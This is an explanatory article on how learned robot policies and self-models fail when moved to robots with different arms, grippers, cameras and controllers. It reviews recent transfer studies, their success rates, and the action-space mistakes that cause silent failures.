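# How learned robot policies and self-models fail when moved to new bodies, and how to test them first

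## What a robot policy depends on in its body

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into commands for a robot. Engineers often train policies by imitation, where people repeatedly steer a robot through a task by remote control and the policy learns to reproduce their commands. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained on images and text and then trained to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes language models that only pick from a list of ready-made skills.

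A robot's body, or embodiment, consists of its links, joints, motors, gripper, sensors and low-level controller. The gripper, hand or tool at the end of the arm is called the end effector. When engineers reuse a policy on another robot, the source body is the one that supplied the training data and the target body is the new one. Zero-shot transfer means running the policy on the target body with no training data from it. Few-shot transfer allows a small amount. For example, *MOTIF* (2026) combines extensive data from source robots with a few demonstrations on the target.

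Demonstrations from a single body contain patterns from both the task and the body. The gripper closes only after it reaches the cup because the task requires it. How far the elbow bends on the way, and what the gripper's fingers look like in the camera image, depend on the body. A policy can fit the data very well without separating the two kinds of pattern, and this causes no problems until the body changes.

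### How moves between bodies became common

Google's early VLAs, RT-1 and RT-2, learned from one type of robot, with 130,000 recorded episodes for RT-1. Researchers had pooled data across robots before (RoboNet, from around 2020, held 162,000 scripted trajectories), but the practice took off in 2023 with Open X-Embodiment, which merged about 1.4 million trajectories from many laboratories' existing datasets into one format. Google's RT-X models trained on it, and so did Octo and OpenVLA, two policies that laboratories and anyone else could download and try on their own robot arms. However, *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the pooled data covers only a few dozen robot types, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the published evaluations do not establish generalization to arbitrary unseen robots.

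For *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) collected 76,000 successful demonstrations, about 350 hours, at 13 institutions. Every institution used the same hardware: a Franka Panda arm with seven joints, a two-finger Robotiq 2F-85 gripper, two cameras on tripods and one on the wrist. The collectors took this rig through 564 scenes and moved the tripods from scene to scene, varying nearly everything except the arm, the gripper and the wrist camera.

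In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) took π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, trained it further on the DROID data, and ran it on a YAM, a light six-joint research arm with its own gripper. The YAM differs from the Franka in control as well as shape. The Franka has a torque sensor at each joint and accepts torque or position commands 1,000 times a second, according to *TC-IDM* (2026). For the YAM, the maker I2RT's *yam arm* lists a joint-position servo with gravity compensation.

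### One turn of the control cycle

On its original Franka, the policy might be told to put a marker in a cup. At the start of a cycle, it receives a wrist image, an external image, the instruction, and eight numbers: seven joint angles and the gripper opening. Roboticists call a robot's readings of its own joints proprioception. The vision encoder cuts each image into 256 square patches, and the network combines these with the instruction and the joint readings.

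The policy outputs an action chunk, a short run of future targets. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, give typical figures of 0.5 to 2 seconds per chunk at 10 to 50 targets a second. One pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, which is too slow to compute each target separately. New images don't affect the motion while the robot works through a chunk, so if someone knocks the cup sideways, the arm keeps moving toward where the cup was.

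The targets belong to the policy's action space, which is the set of commands it can issue, with their units, reference frame and timing. Some policies, like this one, output joint angles, while others output a pose (position and orientation) for the end effector. Either can be absolute ("go to this angle") or a delta ("move 2 cm forward from here").

The network's raw numbers are not yet in radians or centimetres. Engineers rescale each action dimension before training, using statistics from the dataset, and at run time the software has to undo the scaling. This step is unnormalization. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, writes a common version as

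$$a_i = q_{01,i} + z_i\,(q_{99,i} - q_{01,i})$$

where $z_i$ is the network's output for dimension $i$, and $q_{01,i}$ and $q_{99,i}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that dimension in the dataset. Suppose the output is 0.75. If steps in the dataset ran from −1 to 1 cm, the robot gets a command of 0.5 cm. With statistics from a dataset whose steps ran from −3 to 3 cm, the same output becomes 1.5 cm. Other systems use different statistics for the same purpose; *Imp-ACT* (2026) scales by the mean and standard deviation, on chunks of 50 targets that cover one second.

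The target then goes to the low-level controller, on most arms a servo that runs up to 1,000 times a second. For each joint it sets a motor torque of roughly

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) + K_d\,(\dot q^{*} - \dot q)$$

where $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle, and the dotted terms are velocities. The gains $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed numbers that set how hard the joint pulls toward its target. Torque appears in neither the policy's inputs nor its outputs, yet the policy's targets carry assumptions about it. A target slightly below a tabletop makes the gripper press on the table, and how hard it presses depends on $K_p$. Demonstrations full of such targets therefore teach pressing depths that suit one set of gains. Zhang and Deng put this as a general rule: a target is correct only under the gains that applied in training. They add that the servo cannot tell intended contact from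 an obstacle. It pushes harder as the error grows, until something yields or a limit trips.

The gripper touches the marker, the scene changes, the cameras and joint sensors record the result, and the cycle begins again.

The robot executes $C(U_k(z_t))$, where $z_t$ is the network's output at time $t$, $U_k$ is the unnormalizer that the configuration selects, and $C$ is the controller's conventions. Two robots with identical weights can therefore run different policies, so Tai concludes that a safety reviewer who approves only the weights has not approved the policy the robot will run. Tai counts any field that changes the physical action as part of the policy, wherever the software stores it, rather than treating a wrong setting as just a configuration bug. That seems right for anyone moving a policy between bodies, since those fields are the ones that have to change.

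### Where a new body breaks the cycle

A new body can change the policy's visual and other sensory input, what its commands mean, how the body responds to them, and what the robot can reach or grip.

Visual problems arise mainly in the wrist camera's images. The end effector fills a large and constant part of every image, so a policy trained on one gripper learns to rely on that gripper's appearance. Zha and colleagues report that altering the gripper or shifting the wrist camera is enough to stop current VLAs from working zero-shot. Joint readings also differ between arms. The YAM supplies six joint angles, but the policy takes seven. Even when two arms have the same number of joints, each maker chooses its own zero position and direction of positive rotation.

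The meaning of a command depends on the action space. Joint angles recorded on a Franka don't produce a useful posture on a YAM. End-effector deltas transfer better, which is why pooled datasets favour them, but Zhang and Deng point out that each delta starts from the arm's actual position, so one slip shifts every later target. Absolute targets correct such errors at the next step, but they are defined in a frame specific to one body. Mistakes with action spaces are often silent failures, which raise no error and leave the policy's outputs looking normal. For example, software that loads the wrong statistics for unnormalization will still run, and the network's outputs will look the same as before.

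A robot's dynamics are the forces, masses and delays that determine how its body responds to a command, while its kinematics are the geometry of its possible movements. Two arms can receive the same correct target and follow it differently because one has softer gains, more friction or a longer delay. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that a shared command format does not remove these differences. The same command to move slightly forward can make one robot press harder than another. This hardly matters in free space, but it can decide whether a peg enters a hole.

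Converting commands from one robot to another cannot overcome limits in reach and grip. An object's position and orientation in space take six numbers to specify, so a seven-joint arm such as the Franka has one spare degree of freedom. It can hold its gripper still while moving its elbow clear of a shelf, which a six-joint YAM generally cannot do. Grippers also differ in opening and strength. Robotiq's *6. Specifications* (2019) lists an opening of 85 mm and a grasp force of 20 to 235 newtons for the 2F-85. A box 80 mm wide fits between its fingers but may not fit between another gripper's.

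These faults combine. Domae and colleagues describe a robot whose model correctly predicts how an object should move, but whose gripper then slips. The immediate failure is in the contact, but a second cause may be that the method never allowed for the new gripper touching the object differently.

Researchers disagree about which problem matters most. Piseno and colleagues argue that the wrist camera's view of the end effector is what limits zero-shot transfer, and that standard calculations can handle the geometry. Zha and colleagues blame training that ties a policy to one robot's control conventions. In controlled comparisons, Piseno and colleagues only hid the gripper from the policy, while Zha and colleagues changed only how training represents actions. Both changes helped, so the results are compatible. In the *Cloak* experiments, the comparison policy's commands were already converted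 for the new arm, so the results measure how much trouble vision causes after that conversion. They can't show that commands are the lesser problem on a robot without it.

### Self-models and knowledge buried in the weights

A self-model predicts a robot's own shape or motion from its commands. It may be a separate component that engineers can inspect, or it may be implicit in a network.

The oldest explicit kind is the kinematic model, which software builds from a file describing the robot's links and joints. For an arm with two links of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ moving in a plane, the hand is at

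$$x = l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin\theta_1 + l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

If a robot arm has two 30 cm links, the first horizontal and the second pointing straight up, its hand is 30 cm out and 30 cm up from the first joint. If the second link is only 25 cm long, the same joint angles leave the hand 5 cm too low. Forward kinematics computes the hand's position from the joint angles, and inverse kinematics finds joint angles that put the hand in a wanted position. Piseno and colleagues use both. They compute where the policy's command would put a Franka arm's fingertips, then solve for the joint angles that put a YAM arm's fingertips in the same place. They also convert the YAM's joint readings into the matching Franka readings before passing them to the policy.

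A forward model predicts the robot's next state from its present state and a command. Engineers can train one on recorded movements, so that it captures delays and friction that a description file leaves out. *Mirage* (2024) pairs the source policy with such a model to compensate for differences in control gains between robots. A third kind of self-model maps the space the body fills, so that software can check whether a point lies inside the robot at a given set of joint angles. A world model is broader than these self-models, as it is a learned simulator that predicts future observations of the whole scene from current ones and planned actions. In people and animals, the counterpart to the self-model is the body schema, the representation of the body's layout and posture that guides movement.

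Anyone can check an explicit self-model by commanding a movement and comparing the arm's measured position with the predicted one. The difference is the self-prediction error. Explicit models can still be wrong. For example, Piseno and colleagues found the wrist-camera positions recorded in the DROID dataset too noisy for their purpose and had to estimate them again.

When a policy's knowledge of its body is stored in its weights, no one can check it directly. No file lists the link lengths that π0.5 learned from the Franka data, so no one can swap them for the YAM's. Zha and colleagues looked for traces of this knowledge by averaging the network's internal features just before the action output and plotting them in two dimensions. With a conventional training recipe, features from unseen robots overlapped little with those from the training robots. With their own recipe, which has the model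 describe movements in ordinary language ("move forward 5 cm"), the two overlapped closely. Such plots distort distances and are weak evidence on their own, but the recipe also lowered the error in predicting actions on unseen robots from 0.168 to 0.151, a modest gain given how closely the features overlapped.

### Transfer as a change of context

The standard mathematical description of such problems is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and a reward. A contextual version lets these depend on some background condition, here the body $e$:

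$$M_e = (\mathcal{S}_e,\ \mathcal{A}_e,\ \mathcal{O}_e,\ P_e,\ r)$$

The states $\mathcal{S}_e$, actions $\mathcal{A}_e$, observations $\mathcal{O}_e$ and dynamics $P_e$ depend on the body $e$, but the reward $r$ does not. *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments* (2025) uses a definition of this form, in which the context is a description of the robot's limbs. In *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) call transfer between bodies a structured context shift because the goal can stay fixed while sensing, geometry, dynamics and the mapping of actions change.

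Moving a policy $\pi$ then means finding two converters. One, $f$, turns the target's observations into inputs like those from the source body. The other, $g$, turns the policy's outputs into commands the target can execute. The robot runs $g \circ \pi \circ f$, and the transfer is good to the extent that its expected total reward on the target,

$$J_{\text{target}}(g \circ \pi \circ f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

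comes close to what $\pi$ earns on the source. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the move from Franka to YAM, $f$ and $g$ are the fingertip calculations, together with whatever engineers do to the images.

The reward has to refer to the outcome in the world, in this case the marker being in the cup, because a reward written in Franka joint angles has no meaning on a YAM. If the cup is beyond the YAM's reach, no choice of $f$ and $g$ will help, and neither will retraining. A low score on the target robot may therefore reflect its physical limits more than a bad transfer.

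A harder problem arises when the inputs don't identify $e$. *PEAC* (2024) treats the unknown body as a source of partial observability, meaning that the inputs omit something the right action depends on. A policy can infer how its current body behaves if its inputs include past commands and their results. Mehta and colleagues note that several recent policies, including OpenVLA and π0, use only the current observation. A slow motor and a normal one look the same in a single frame, so such policies can't tell them apart.

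## How much success to expect on an unseen robot

Published success rates for policies on unseen robots range from zero to about 80%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what testers meant by "unseen". Some ran a policy on a robot absent from its training data. Others used a robot the policy could already control, but gave it a task that only other robots had demonstrated. Still others swapped the arm and kept the gripper. Anyone predicting how well a policy will work on a new robot therefore needs the success rate from the test most like their own case.

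### Describing movements in words

In February 2026 Zha and colleagues published language-action pre-training (LAP), a recipe for having the model describe movements in ordinary language, along with a policy called LAP-3B. Most VLA recipes have the model produce arbitrary codes for motor commands. Zha and colleagues suspected that learning these codes erodes the general visual knowledge that should carry over to new robots.

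A program writes the descriptions, so nobody has to label anything by hand. It adds up how far the end effector moved in each chunk of 16 time steps and fills in a sentence template. It rounds distances to whole centimetres and angles to whole degrees, and leaves out movements that round to zero. Half the sentences describe the motion relative to the robot's base and half relative to the end effector, and the prompt specifies which frame is used. The model then learns to predict the sentence from the camera images, the instruction and the end effector's pose.

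Generating sentences is too slow for control, so the robot doesn't wait for them at run time. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the large model's internal features and outputs continuous targets, which lets the system run at 25 Hz on a desktop graphics card. During training, Zha and colleagues prevent the expert's errors from changing the large model, so the large model learns only from the sentences. They also use the same scaling statistics for every robot, including new ones, so nobody has to pick a dataset's statistics for an unseen arm and risk a silent failure by picking the wrong ones.

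LAP-3B was tested on four single-arm set-ups. The training data included one of them, the DROID rig. The other three were new: a Franka with an unfamiliar gripper and wrist-camera mount, a seven-joint Kinova arm, and a YAM with one external camera and none on the wrist. Each set-up had two tasks, such as pulling a tissue from its box or pouring from a bowl, with 20 attempts per task. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Without extra training, LAP-3B averaged just over 50% on the three new set-ups. That average comes from 120 attempts, so its margin of error is about nine points either way. The study's total of more than 1,300 trials covers all its experiments, including those with extra training.

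Five openly released VLAs scored zero on all three new set-ups. Four of them (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, X-VLA and the base version of π0.5) also achieved next to nothing on the familiar DROID rig, so their zeros on the new set-ups are weak evidence about the effect of changing the body. π0.5-DROID, the version with further training on DROID data, provides better evidence. It did about as well as LAP-3B on the DROID rig but scored zero on the new set-ups, including the Franka that differed only in its gripper and wrist camera.

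The better evidence for LAP's method is a comparison in which Zha and colleagues trained several policies with the same architecture and data, changing only how the large model learned about actions. One policy used FAST tokens, codes from a learned compression scheme. Another gave the large model no action training and left that learning to the action expert. On the DROID rig, LAP-3B beat both by about 15 points. On the new robots, its success rate was roughly double that of the better of the two, a lead of about 30 points. Perhaps half of LAP's lead on new robots therefore comes from being a better policy in general and the rest from better transfer, but the averages are rounded, so the split is imprecise.

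Another policy wrote actions as plain digits and ended up predicting almost no movement, so putting actions into text is not enough by itself. Zha and colleagues had made the same approach work on a small, clean simulation benchmark, and they blame the failure on the noise and variety of the large dataset.

When the weaker policies failed, their movements could still look competent at a glance. On the YAM, the policy whose large model had no action training reached past the tissue and grabbed the box. When asked to sort objects into a basket, that policy and the FAST policy both moved the gripper straight to the basket without picking anything up.

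LAP's 50% comes from fairly simple tabletop tasks on single arms. Piseno and colleagues object that the grippers looked alike, and the YAM had no wrist camera, so its gripper never filled an image. For harder tasks, such as folding a towel or hanging a roll of tape on a rack, Zha and colleagues, who developed LAP, collected demonstrations on the target robot.

### A familiar robot with a new task

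*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of move, to a robot that was in the training data but not doing the tested task. The policy, from Physical Intelligence, has about five billion parameters and was trained on data from many robots. These included a pair of UR5e industrial arms doing various tasks, but never laundry. The folding demonstrations came from other robots, mostly a pair of small, light arms. The paper reports an 80% success rate for folding a T-shirt with the UR5e pair.

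Moving the policy from the small arms to the UR5e arms is hard in some respects. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and take 20 commands a second instead of 50. People operating the small arms often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, the policy grasped straight down, which suits the arms' position better.

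For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control, with three attempts each and no practice. They averaged 375 hours of experience across robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 80% for the policy. A second model, with 14 billion parameters, guided the policy by generating pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues ran that model on four data-centre graphics processors and the policy on a fifth.

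More generally, they put success at 60 to 80% for unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many tasks in the training data. They add that, with a dataset this large, it is hard to establish what the policy has never seen.

Someone whose robot is missing from the training data shouldn't expect these figures. The policy had already learned from the other tasks how the UR5e's cameras, joints and motors behave, so only the task was new. This may also explain why Ai and colleagues, with earlier models, found no clear gain from end-effector commands over joint angles, although end-effector commands usually work better with pooled datasets. Joint angles do little harm when the data already contains the target robot's joint conventions, but the policy can't learn those conventions if the robot is absent from the data.

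### A new arm with the old gripper

In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (October 2026), Yi, Zhang and colleagues tested a policy on a new arm while keeping nearly everything else the same. They trained a general vision-language model on demonstrations from a six-joint UR3, then ran it on a seven-joint Flexiv with no further training. Both arms had the same Robotiq gripper and started from matching gripper positions. The policy did not use the external camera on either arm.

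The six tasks included opening a laptop, hanging a cup on a peg and putting a cube in a drawer. Each robot attempted each task 30 times. The UR3 succeeded in 115 of 180 attempts (63.9%) and the Flexiv in 112 (62.2%), and their success counts on each task differed by at most one. A test of this size could miss a real loss of up to about ten points, but there is no sign of a collapse like π0.5-DROID's.

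The method largely explains this. Software draws the gripper's axes onto the wrist-camera image and uses a depth camera to measure the distance to the nearest surface ahead. The model outputs a direction, a distance in centimetres, a rotation and a gripper opening. Inverse kinematics then converts these into joint angles for whichever arm is attached. The model therefore doesn't have to account for the arm's shape, and the gripper, which does appear in the image, stayed the same.

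*RDT2* (2026) applies a similar principle at a larger scale, using over 10,000 hours of demonstrations collected from people holding a portable device, and reports transfer to several robot platforms. Zha and colleagues point out that this relies on the new robot having the same gripper and wrist-camera arrangement as the device. This is restrictive for a laboratory that wants to keep its existing hands, but if a laboratory can bolt the original gripper and camera onto a new arm, doing so may be the cheapest way to avoid a large drop in success.

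The broadest claim about new robots is in Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), the October announcement of a policy called Dream-1. The company offers the policy through an online service from $3 an hour, for robots with two arms and parallel grippers, and says it needs no data from the new robot. The announcement's clips show 27 unseen robots in simulation and some real ones, including the PR2, a research robot released 18 years ago. Dream Labs picked the simulated clips, up to five for each robot. They show that the policy can work on a wide range of bodies, but a buyer can't judge from selected successes how often it will fail. The company itself reports "early signs" of generalization to new bodies.

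### Data from another robot

Dream-1 comes from the team behind DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues built at NVIDIA and described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). DreamZero starts from a video generator and predicts future camera frames together with the actions that would produce them. In one experiment, 20 minutes of data from a two-armed YAM robot raised DreamZero's average task progress from 38.3% to 55.4%.

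This number comes from a test on an AgiBot G1, a robot for which DreamZero already had about 500 hours of data, so it doesn't show how well a policy moves to a new body. The YAM supplied video of nine tasks missing from that data, without any record of its commands. DreamZero could learn from the video how the tasks should unfold, but it had learned how to move the AgiBot from the AgiBot's own data. Twelve minutes of video of people doing the tasks helped about as much, raising progress to 54.3%.

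The 17-point gain is also uncertain. Ye and colleagues give standard errors of 7.6 and 9.5 points for the two averages, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 12. The version with YAM video received 10,000 more training steps than the baseline, which may explain some of the improvement.

DreamZero did transfer to a new body in a separate experiment. Ye and colleagues trained the AgiBot version further on 55 recordings from the YAM, about 30 minutes of data. It could then follow instructions to pick up and place objects that weren't in the recordings, such as teddy bears and cup noodles. This is few-shot transfer, and Ye and colleagues think it worked partly because the robots look alike, since both have two arms with parallel grippers.

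Task progress is a more generous measure than success because it gives partial credit. On unseen tasks with a Franka, DreamZero averaged 49% progress but completed only 22.5% of its attempts. The following table includes both measures, so its results are not all directly comparable.

| Policy | Robot in the test | What was new | What stayed familiar | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
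| LAP-3B | Altered Franka, Kinova, YAM | Arm, or gripper and camera | Single arm, simple tabletop tasks | Over 50% success | Zha and colleagues, its developers |
| π0.7 | Two UR5e arms | Shirt folding on this robot | The robot, from other tasks | 80% success | Ai and colleagues, its developers |
| Fine-tuned vision-language model | Flexiv | The arm | Gripper, tasks, starting positions | 62.2% success, from 63.9% | Yi and colleagues, its developers |
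| DreamZero | AgiBot G1 | Nine tasks | The robot | 55.4% progress, from 38.3% | Ye and colleagues, its developers |
| Dream-1 | Various two-armed robots | The whole robot | Two arms, parallel grippers | Selected clips | Dream Labs, its developer |

### Whether a similar body helps

*Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026) tests whether engineers can forecast success by measuring how alike two robots are. It uses 29 simulated robots: 14 arms, seven quadrupeds, and eight humanoids or other bipeds.

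The policies are small networks with three parts. An encoder takes in the robot's readings, a core does the shared work, and an output layer produces that robot's commands. To make a transfer, the experimenters copied the core from a source robot and froze it, then trained a new encoder and output layer on 30 demonstrations from the target. They compared the result with a network that learned everything from the same 30 demonstrations:

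$$\text{transfer gain} = \text{success with the source's core} - \text{success from scratch}$$

The 29 robots form 812 ordered pairs of source and target. Average success was 35.4% with a borrowed core and 34.6% without one, a gain of 0.83 percentage points. The median gain was zero. The study describes each body with 13 numbers, including its mass, joint count, payload and workspace, and uses them to measure the distance between bodies. The correlation between distance and gain was 0.04 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.11). It would be negative if similar robots transferred better.

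The spread of the results is even stronger evidence. For a given target, success varied less across the 28 possible sources than chance alone would produce in 50 test episodes. There was therefore no variation beyond chance that distance, or any other comparison of source and target, could predict.

#### The acceptance gate

The study checks its main claims with an "acceptance gate", a program that passes a claim only if it beats the best trivial explanation, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, and the body matters for the task. Repeated training runs on the same pair of robots count as one observation, because treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

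A separate experiment measured how much a shared policy trained on 28 robots helped a 29th. A predictor with access to all 13 body features ranked the held-out robots well, with a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual gain, but a rule based only on whether the robot was an arm reached 0.83. When trained from scratch, arms succeeded about 12% of the time and had plenty of room to improve, while legged robots started near 62% and gained almost nothing. The predictor had learned which robots had the harder tasks, and among the arms alone it had no reliable skill.

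Despite its main result, the same experiment shows that some transfer is possible. Arms gained 39 points on average from the policy trained on the other 28 robots. A core from many sources, with all their data, helped a great deal, while a core from one source barely helped.

#### The same-body control and the diversity test

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. To check this, the experimenters cut the target data for three arms to five demonstrations and compared a core from the same robot with one from a different robot. The same-robot core gained 12.1 points and the other gained 5.4, and the same-robot core did better in all ten repetitions, so the method can detect transfer. However, some of the extra benefit may come from the task, because the same-robot source had already trained on the exact test task.

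In the same study, training on more kinds of robots showed no benefit when the total number of episodes stayed the same. When the experimenters spread 60 episodes over six robots instead of one, average success changed by −2.6 points, with an interval from −9.2 to 3.4. Six robots did no better than one with totals of 30 or 120 episodes either. Success on a held-out Franka Panda did rise from 57% to 94% as the number of source robots grew, but each added robot brought its own episodes, so the amount of data grew too.

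### A thousand simulated bodies

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about variety. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods that varied in limb length, number of knees and joint limits. They trained a separate expert policy to walk with each body, then trained one policy to imitate the experts. This policy receives a description of every joint, taken from the robot's description file. The researchers held out about a fifth of the bodies from training for the test.

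As the share of training bodies grew from 5% to 100%, the policy's average reward on unseen bodies rose from 18 to nearly 30. Quadrupeds and hexapods stopped improving at around 100 training bodies, while humanoids, which are less stable, kept improving. To test whether data volume could explain the rise, the researchers kept just 5% of the bodies and added more recordings of each. Performance levelled off once the amount of data had increased fourfold.

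The best policy, trained on 817 bodies, also controlled walking on two real robots outside the training set, the Unitree Go2 quadruped and the H1 humanoid, though it did less well on the H1. Both robots resemble some of the generated bodies, so this tests how the policy handles new bodies within a range that the training set covered well.

According to the 812-pair study, this comparison doesn't hold the total amount of data fixed. That objection is much weaker once extra data on the same bodies stops helping, because the amount of data alone then can't explain the rest of the rise. A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that the two studies cover different ranges. One compares one source robot with six, using at most 120 episodes, while the other compares about 40 bodies with 817, using two billion recorded steps. Splitting scarce data between robots leaves too little to learn any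 of them well, whereas a policy with plenty of data can run out of new things to learn from the bodies it has.

Pooled manipulation data covers a few dozen robot types, which would put it near the low end of the walking study's range. If the same curve held for arms and grippers, adding more robot types would help a lot. But we can't assume it does, because the walking policies covered only flat ground and didn't involve handling objects.

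### What small policies can say about large ones

The 812-pair study gives little direct information about policies like LAP-3B or π0.7. Its networks learned from dozens of episodes, had no pretraining on images and text, and kept a frozen core from one source robot. The large policies learned from many robots at once and adjusted most or all of their weights. The study limits its claims to imitation learning in simulation with hand-chosen descriptions of the body.

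Results from a large model hint that the size of the change in body matters. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 and its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6, on several rearrangement tasks that had been demonstrated on other robots. All three models transferred table setting well to a pair of small arms when it had been demonstrated on several types of robot. For tasks demonstrated only on the big UR5e arms, π0.5 did very poorly on the small arms, while π0.6 and π0.7 performed adequately. When a shirt-bagging task was moved from two small arms to a single UR5e arm, π0.7 did much better than both predecessors. But each size of change was tested with a different task, so we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the bodies.

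Even so, the study's advice against choosing a source by overall similarity looks sound for large models, for a reason its own experiments don't test. The 13 body features it used leave out the gripper's appearance and the camera's position. By those features, a Franka with a new gripper and camera mount is almost the same robot as before, yet π0.5-DROID's success rate fell to zero on it. Yi and colleagues transferred between a UR3 and a Flexiv with almost no loss in performance, although the two differ in joint count, shape and low-level control. It makes more sense to check whether each part the policy depends on has changed, and whether anything compensates for the change.

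The study recommends measuring how hard the task is on the target robot, because that difficulty determined how well its transferred policies performed. Training a large policy from scratch would measure this but take a lot of resources. Ai and colleagues' comparison with human operators suggests that having a skilled person attempt the task on the new robot by remote control would take fewer. A policy that fails half the time may have transferred well if the person also fails half the time, but if the person nearly always succeeds, the same score points to a problem with the transfer.

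### Running as is, adapting, or sharing only the plan

For a single arm with a two-finger gripper doing simple tasks, LAP's result suggests a reasonable first guess of 50% success if the policy was designed to transfer and zero if it wasn't. Whether 50% is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. For example, a robot that drops a towel can try again.

Yi and colleagues directly compared zero-shot control with adaptation. They gave the drawn axes and distance readings to a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model not yet trained on robot data, and had it control the UR3. On six easy tasks, such as grasping a cucumber and closing a laptop, it succeeded in 79.4% of attempts. They also trained π0.5 further on demonstrations from the same arm. Its success rate was 43.9% with 10 demonstrations per task, 76.1% with 30, and 96.7% with 50.

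After being adapted with 50 demonstrations, π0.5 scored higher than the vision-language model on the original objects, but it was less robust. When the testers brought in new objects and varied their colours and positions, π0.5 dropped from 96.7% to 40.2%, while the vision-language model's score barely changed, at 77.3%. An engineer who adapts a policy should therefore vary the objects in the demonstrations as much as the job will, and should be wary of a high score on the original objects.

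The untrained model generally failed at harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg, until Yi and colleagues trained it on demonstrations. Its success rate fell to zero when either the drawn axes or the depth readings were removed, so it needs a well-calibrated camera. Without reasoning before each movement, it succeeded only 11.7% of the time. Larger general models may be able to do more, as the most advanced commercial ones, including GPT-6 Astra, did better in the same test.

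The starting policy affects how much data adaptation takes. On the tape-hanging task, Zha and colleagues got LAP-3B to about 50% task progress on a YAM with 20 demonstrations. The policies they compared it with needed about two and a half times as many demonstrations.

A third option is to share only the plan between robots and leave the movements to skills built for each body. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Unitree G1 humanoid. A general vision-language model selects each step from a handful of skills: walk somewhere, pick something up, put it down, open a drawer, or take something out of a drawer. It calls these skills directly, without a VLA in between. The robot first explores the room, and the system builds a simulated copy of the room so that the model's plans can account for things outside the robot's current view.

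Each skill takes a target and returns the outcome. It retries after some errors and passes others to the model, which can change the plan. In a kitchen it hadn't seen before, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw out spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer. These demonstrations of two household tasks show what the design can do, but not how reliably it can do it.

The 812-pair study favours a similar division of labour, because what is transferred between robots should be too coarse to depend on their bodies. For example, an instruction to pick up the carton can apply to any robot with a hand. However, both HomeBody demonstrations use the G1, and a team with a different humanoid would have to build the same skills for it before using the planner. The approach suits jobs that break down into walking, picking and placing. Folding a shirt would require a folding skill, and if that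 skill is a policy learned on another robot, the team still has to solve the transfer problem.

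## Connecting the policy's outputs to the new robot's controls

A policy for a single arm often outputs seven numbers per step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The surrounding software defines whether 0.5 means half a metre or half of some range, and whether "forward" points away from the robot's base or along the gripper's fingers. Someone has to set these conventions again for the new robot.

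Mistakes are easy to make even when the robot stays the same. *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce the published simulation scores of six VLAs. It mostly succeeded, but found that one undocumented setting could shift a success rate by as much as 55 points.

### Joint angles or hand poses

*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of expressing actions in more than 13,000 attempts on real arms. Policies that output joint angles usually did better than those that output end-effector poses when they trained and ran on one robot with plenty of data. The gap narrowed, and sometimes reversed, when a policy learned from two makes of arm or started from a pretrained VLA.

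If two arms have different numbers of joints, software will usually reject commands meant for the other. Arms with the same number of joints are more dangerous because the software accepts the commands. If one joint measures rotation in the opposite direction, a command to hold it at 40° sends it to −40° by the original arm's convention, an error of 80°. The arm swings into an odd posture on its first command, and the error is largest for joints far from zero.

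### Absolute targets and relative steps

Absolute and relative commands can both consist of seven numbers, so software can't tell them apart by format. Choi and colleagues report that when the two were confused, the positions accumulated, the robot ran off course and the success rate was zero.

Confusing absolute targets with relative steps can make the robot's first movement large. If a policy outputs an absolute target 40 cm in front of the base, a controller that expects relative steps moves the hand 40 cm forward, then tries to move it another 40 cm at each step until the arm reaches a limit. If the policy outputs relative steps but the controller expects absolute targets, a 1 cm step becomes a target 1 cm from the origin of the robot's base, and the arm folds in toward itself.

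Action chunks add another ambiguity, because each relative target can be measured from the previous target (step-wise) or from the hand's position at the start of the chunk (chunk-wise). To move 5 cm in five equal steps, a step-wise policy outputs 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 cm and a chunk-wise policy outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 cm. If the software adds up chunk-wise outputs as if they were step-wise, the hand travels 15 cm. If it treats step-wise outputs as chunk-wise, the hand moves 1 cm and stops.

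Feng and colleagues found that chunk-wise steps did better, by about 10% on average over three tasks. They explain this by how prediction errors spread. Adding up $k$ steps multiplies the errors by a triangular matrix of ones, which can enlarge them by a factor of up to about

$$\frac{2k+1}{\pi}.$$

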